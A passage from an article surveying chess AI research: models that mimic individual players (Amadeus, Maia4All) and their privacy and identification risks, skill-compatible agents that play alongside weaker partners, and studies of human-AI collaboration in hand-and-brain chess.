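Telling the parents protects them from deception but does nothing for the tutor. Asking for the tutor's consent, and paying for it, would help a good deal, but it would not help the colleagues, who lose their jobs under an agreement they had no part in.

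The tutor's reputation is also at risk, and a more accurate model can do more total harm because its errors, though rarer, are more believable. If a crude model is rude to a child, parents will blame the software. But if 99 of a model's 100 replies are what the tutor would have said, parents will probably believe the tutor would have said the rude one too. A label saying "this is a model" does not prevent this, because people trust the model based on its record. Even a perfect copy could reveal things the tutor would rather keep private.

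Modeling oneself avoids most of the consent problem. A chess coach could let many students play against a copy at once and charge less than for a game in person. What the coach tells students about the copy then matters more, because people value personal effort differently from automated work. A thank-you note, for example, means less if software wrote it. A copy can also spread its owner's faults, as when someone prone to offensive remarks uses copies on several dating sites.

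### Amadeus: do models of two people play like those two people?

The mimetic models paper also discusses simulating events that never happened, such as the 1975 world championship match that Bobby Fischer forfeited to Anatoly Karpov. Models of the two players could play the match, and the result might change how people think of both men, although nobody could check whether it was accurate.

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested this kind of simulation by having models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, play one another and comparing the results with 1,609 real games between the same players. Hanna modeled the players using only their games against people outside the group. The base model, which has the same design as Maia-3, was trained on games in which none of the eight took part.

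The comparison used total variation distance, the smallest share of simulated games that would have to change for the frequencies to match the real ones. When both sides used a general model of elite play, 55% of games would have needed a different opening and 16% a different result. Hanna tried two ways of making the models personal:

- Reordering the general model's five likeliest moves to suit the player reduced the distance for openings to 44%, but did nothing for results.
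- Replacing the rating that the model receives with numbers learned for that player reduced the distance for results from 16.4% to 15.0%, and for openings only to 54%.

Part of the remaining distance is noise, because some pairs had played only 25 real games. The models did learn something about individual players. With the reordering method, the correct assignment of the eight models to the eight names matched the real openings best out of 40,320 possible assignments. But the results of the games, which matter most for reputations, were hardly closer to reality than with the general model. On this evidence, we could learn very little from a simulated match between Fischer and Karpov about who would have won.

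### Maia4All: a personal model from 20 games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. Tang, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia4All for players with fewer games. They first fine-tuned Maia-2 on 1,100 very active players, 100 at each of 11 rating levels, and gave each of these "prototypes" a list of 128 numbers describing how they play. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar games and averages their numbers. The program then adjusts only those 128 numbers to fit the new player's games, which limits overfitting.

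With about 20 games per player, Maia4All matched 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Fine-tuning had needed players with 5,000 games for a gain of that size, so Tang and colleagues call Maia4All 250 times more efficient. The median player in that group supplied 2,400 games for training, which makes the figure closer to 120 times. Both parts of the method contributed. The fine-tuned network matched 50.1% of moves when it had only the player's rating, 51.7% after finding similar prototypes, and 53.2% after adjusting to the player's own games.

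The network that finds similar prototypes can also identify individual players. Given about 20 games by one player, it picked that player out of the 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time.

The researchers tried the same approach on writing, with a language model and 100 prolific authors as prototypes. They then modeled 30 lesser-known authors from 2,000 tokens of text each (perhaps 1,500 words), and starting from similar prototypes slightly improved predictions for 22 of them. Park and colleagues, whose work Hanna describes, went further, using language models to model 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. The models predicted people's answers to new survey questions 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, which makes the job interview case less hypothetical than it was in 2022.

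Personal models once required thousands of games, so only enthusiasts and professionals had to worry about becoming targets. Now anyone who has played for a few evenings could become one. Keeping one's data private also gives less protection, because the model is built mostly from other people's data, and someone who deletes all but 20 of their games still leaves enough to build one.

The danger to anonymity is more immediate than the danger of imitation. An active player who opens a secret account is in much the same position as the players in the identification test, with a long public record that can be compared with 20 new games. A copy made from 20 games is still crude. Its move-prediction accuracy is less than two percentage points higher than that of a model given only the player's rating, so most of its mistakes are weak evidence about the player it copies.

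## Designing strong AI that works with weaker partners

Once a program can predict how a weaker player will move, a stronger program can plan around those moves. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade, McIlroy-Young and their coauthors built chess programs that do this. They call a strong agent skill-compatible if it performs well while sharing decisions with a much weaker partner.

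Ordinary engines rate a move as if strong play will follow, which is wrong if a weaker partner may have to make the next move. Suppose a sharp move gives a team a 70% chance of winning if it follows up correctly and 40% if it does not. The strong player always finds the follow-up, and the weak player finds it a quarter of the time. The team's chance is then 70% if the strong player moves next and 47.5% if the weak player does, or about 59% overall if each is equally likely to move. A quiet move that gives 62% whoever moves next is therefore better, although an ordinary engine would rate it eight points lower. A skill-compatible agent should prefer the quiet move because the weaker partner can continue well from the resulting position.

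### Two team games

Hamade and his coauthors tested this idea in two games where each side is a team of one strong program and one weak one. In the main experiments, the weak program is Maia 1100.

In the first game, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and they cannot consult each other. The authors compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to the driver at any moment.

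The second game is hand and brain, which is popular with amateurs and grandmasters. The strong agent, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak agent, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. This setup is more like software that narrows down a list of stocks and leaves the final pick to a person. Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often passes over the best move for one that suits his partner.

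In hand and brain, Maia samples its moves from its probabilities, so the strong agent can predict its partner's likely moves but can't be certain which one it will play.

### Tree, Expector and Attuned

The team built three kinds of strong agent.

Tree is Maia with a tree search added. It looks ahead using only Maia's estimates of which moves are likely and who will win, so it mostly examines lines that players rated 1100 would play. Search had made the original Maia worse at predicting people's moves, but Tree only has to find moves that work for the team. It needs no strong engine and works the same way in both games.

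Expector calculates what its partner is likely to do. In hand and brain, it names the type of piece p with the highest value of

Σ P(m | p) × w(m),

where the sum runs over the moves m that a piece of that type can make. P(m | p) is the probability that Maia plays m once it has to move that type of piece, and w(m) is a strong engine's estimate of the team's chance of winning after m.

Suppose Expector must name either the knight or the rook. If it names the knight, Maia has a 0.7 probability of playing a move that leads to a 55% position and a 0.3 probability of playing one that leads to a 30% position, for an average of 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 30 = 47.5%. If it names the rook, Maia is equally likely to play a move worth 52% or one worth 50%, for an average of 51%. Expector therefore names the rook. An agent that picked its own favorite move and announced the piece would name the knight, because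 the best single move is a knight move.

In the coin-flip game, Expector looks two turns past each of its possible moves, one by the opponents and one by its own team. Coin flips decide who plays each turn, so there are four equally likely combinations of players. Expector averages the chance of winning over all four and plays the move with the highest average. This is slow because it requires models of the other three players and many calls to several engines.

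Attuned is a version of Leela that the team trained further on games between pairs of Leela and Maia, separately for each game format. It learns from results what works alongside Maia, without having to simulate its partner explicitly. Hamade and colleagues consider it the most practical of the three agents because it is the easiest to adapt to new settings.

### Worse players but better partners

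Each agent played between 1,000 and 10,000 games with Maia 1100 as its partner, against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia 1100. The scores below count a draw as half a win, so a score above 50% means the agent did better than Leela in the same role. The last column gives each agent's score against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

| Strong agent | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
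|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (coin-flip version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both team games, although every version that can play alone loses heavily to it. (The hand-and-brain version of Expector can't play alone because it names only types of piece.) Their success with Maia therefore does not come from being stronger at chess. Simply being weaker and more like Maia does not explain it either, because a team with a second Maia in the strong agent's role lost most of its games.

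Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move in the coin-flip game reduced the team's chance of winning. Expector's moves lost 1.37 percentage points on average and Leela's lost 1.16, but Expector's Maia lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia. Expector's own moves were about 0.2 points worse than Leela's, while its Maia's moves were more than 0.8 points better than those of Leela's Maia. Tree's Maia had a slightly larger advantage, 0.89 points, but Tree's own moves were 0.76 points worse than Leela's, which helps explain why its team won by less.

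The two Maias differed most when the team was close to winning, because that is when a weak player's mistake can lose the most.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

Expector helped its partner make better moves by leaving it easier positions, and it led the opposing Maia to make worse moves by setting it harder problems. Hamade and colleagues call the first effect helping and the second tricking, and they measure each on the affected player's next move.

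In the coin-flip game, Expector's tricking made the opposing Maia lose 1.38 points per move. Tree's tricking made it lose 0.54 and Attuned's 0.25, while Leela had no such effect. Expector also helped its own partner by 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on which opponent had moved in between, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for Leela. Attuned showed no measurable helping effect beyond Leela's. Attuned and Tree also influenced the two Maias in ways that took more than a couple of moves to appear. Further analysis suggested that this slower influence mattered more for Attuned and Tree than tricking did.

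The researchers then tested Expector's two aims separately. A version that only tried to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and a version that only tried to help its partner scored 57%.

In hand-and-brain, Tree had the best score even though its choices made its partner's moves slightly worse, by 0.2 points, than if Maia had chosen freely. Only Expector improved its partner's moves, and by just 0.3 points. Part of Tree's advantage came from opponents' weaker replies. When Tree's choice of piece made Maia switch to Tree's preferred move, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

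AI that works with a doctor or driver usually has no weak opponent to trick, so the 57% from helping alone is a better guide for those uses than the 66.5% from both effects together. That 57% still beats Leela, so the criterion has some value for supporting a partner. In these games, though, knowing how weak players go wrong was more useful for beating a weak opponent than for helping a weak partner.

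### Unfamiliar partners

The three agents had an advantage in the main experiments because they played with Maia 1100, the model they had been built around. As a harder test, Hamade and colleagues used models of 23 real players as the weak partners, each fitted to one person's games. The median score fell to 53.3%, but the team won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23.

The results were mixed when the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish. Weakened engines make different mistakes from people, so this is as expected if the agents rely on knowing the mistakes their partner makes. The agents have therefore learned to work with partners who play roughly like Maia, but not with weaker partners in general.

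One remedy is for the AI to learn about its partner while they work together. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes this for agents such as household robots, which cannot know in advance who they will work with. After each task, the agent compares the pair's actions with their goal, estimates what the partner can do, and uses the estimate to plan the next task.

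*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes another program outside chess that has worked with real people. The program recognized patterns in its partner's behavior and chose actions to fit them. Pairs of one person and this program earned 22% to 47% more reward than pairs that used a rival method. The two players share a single reward, so none of the gain could come from tricking an opponent.

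### Advice that people can follow

All the weak partners in the 2024 experiments were programs. The closest test of the same idea with people is *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author, Siddhartha Sen, with the 2024 work. It studied an assistant that is allowed to replace a limited number of a player's moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players to follow, which is a problem for the obvious approach of substituting Stockfish's move.

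Narayanan and colleagues' assistant compares V(s), the result the player can expect from position s without help, with Q(s, a), the expected result if the assistant makes move a and the player then continues without help. The assistant chooses the move with the highest Q(s, a) and steps in where the gain, Q(s, a) − V(s), is largest. This is the best possible policy if the assistant may step in only once per game. If it may step in several times, the calculation is only approximate because it leaves out later help.

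Expector looks two turns ahead and then relies on a strong engine's evaluation, whereas this assistant estimates the result of human play through to the end of the game. Its estimates come from a network that Narayanan and colleagues trained on 256 million Lichess positions, with players rated from 400 to 2800.

In simulations, the assistant improved results more than Stockfish's moves did at every skill level, as long as it stepped in only a few times. In a trial with 20 players and 600 games, it significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players and did as well as Stockfish's moves for high-skill players. The trial was small, but it is good evidence that the criterion works for people. It does not show how much of the gain came from helping the players. The network learned from games between people, so a move can have a high expected result because opponents tend to answer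 it badly.

Good advice may affect how people think afterward. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At certain critical moments, players received the best move in some games and only a warning that the moment was important in others. Both kinds of help were better than none. Players who received the move did better on that turn, but then made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Those who received the warning improved less on that turn, but also played better on the following moves.

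The engine's move may have led players into positions they did not understand, in which case a more suitable move would solve the problem. But Poulidis and colleagues also think that players tried less hard when they were given the answer, and an easier move would not change that. Warnings are limited too, because they gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move but gave novices a smaller share.

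### People as partners for Maia

Since October 2024, people have been able to play hand and brain with Maia on the Maia Chess site. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied a variant in which the person chooses each turn whether to be the hand or the brain. The study paired 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, with Maia 1500. Each pair played one full game against a bot rated close to the human player.

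The pairs won 13 games, drew four and lost four. No one played the same bots without Maia, so the score does not show whether Maia helped. On scales from 0 to 6, the players gave Maia an average of 3 for trust and 2.7 for satisfaction.

Several players used a strategy like Expector's. In dangerous positions, they took the role of brain and named a piece with which Maia could do little damage. One wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". But they had to guess what Maia was likely to do, because nobody had told them its rating or how it worked. Although Maia makes human mistakes, it wasn't always easy for its human partners to understand. Two players supposed that it mixed good moves with terrible ones because it sometimes played badly on purpose.

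### When is a team better than its strongest member?

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes two possible meanings of successful collaboration: augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it, and synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. The trial by Narayanan and colleagues is about augmentation. The 2024 team games show neither, because they compare one mixed team with another, and Leela would do much better without a partner who loses three or four points of win probability per move. Skill-compatibility is useful when the weaker partner has to be involved.

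In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) looked for synergy directly. They paired Maia 1900 with Leela, and a third program, the manager, decided whose move to play whenever the two disagreed. The first experiment used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia. Playing alone against a weak setting of Stockfish, Maia scored 40% and Leela 35%.

With a much stronger Stockfish as manager, the team scored at most 50%, although that manager would have scored 94% playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the manager judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game, a mistake that skill-compatible agents are meant to avoid. A manager that learned only from the results of the team's games, and did not see the two suggested moves, brought the team to 54%.

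The advantage disappeared as the partners became less equal. When Leela was slightly stronger than Maia, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but in the two most unequal teams neither did. Even in those teams, a manager allowed to simulate how the game would continue, including the opponent's replies, found a few positions in which playing Maia's move made the team stronger than Leela alone.
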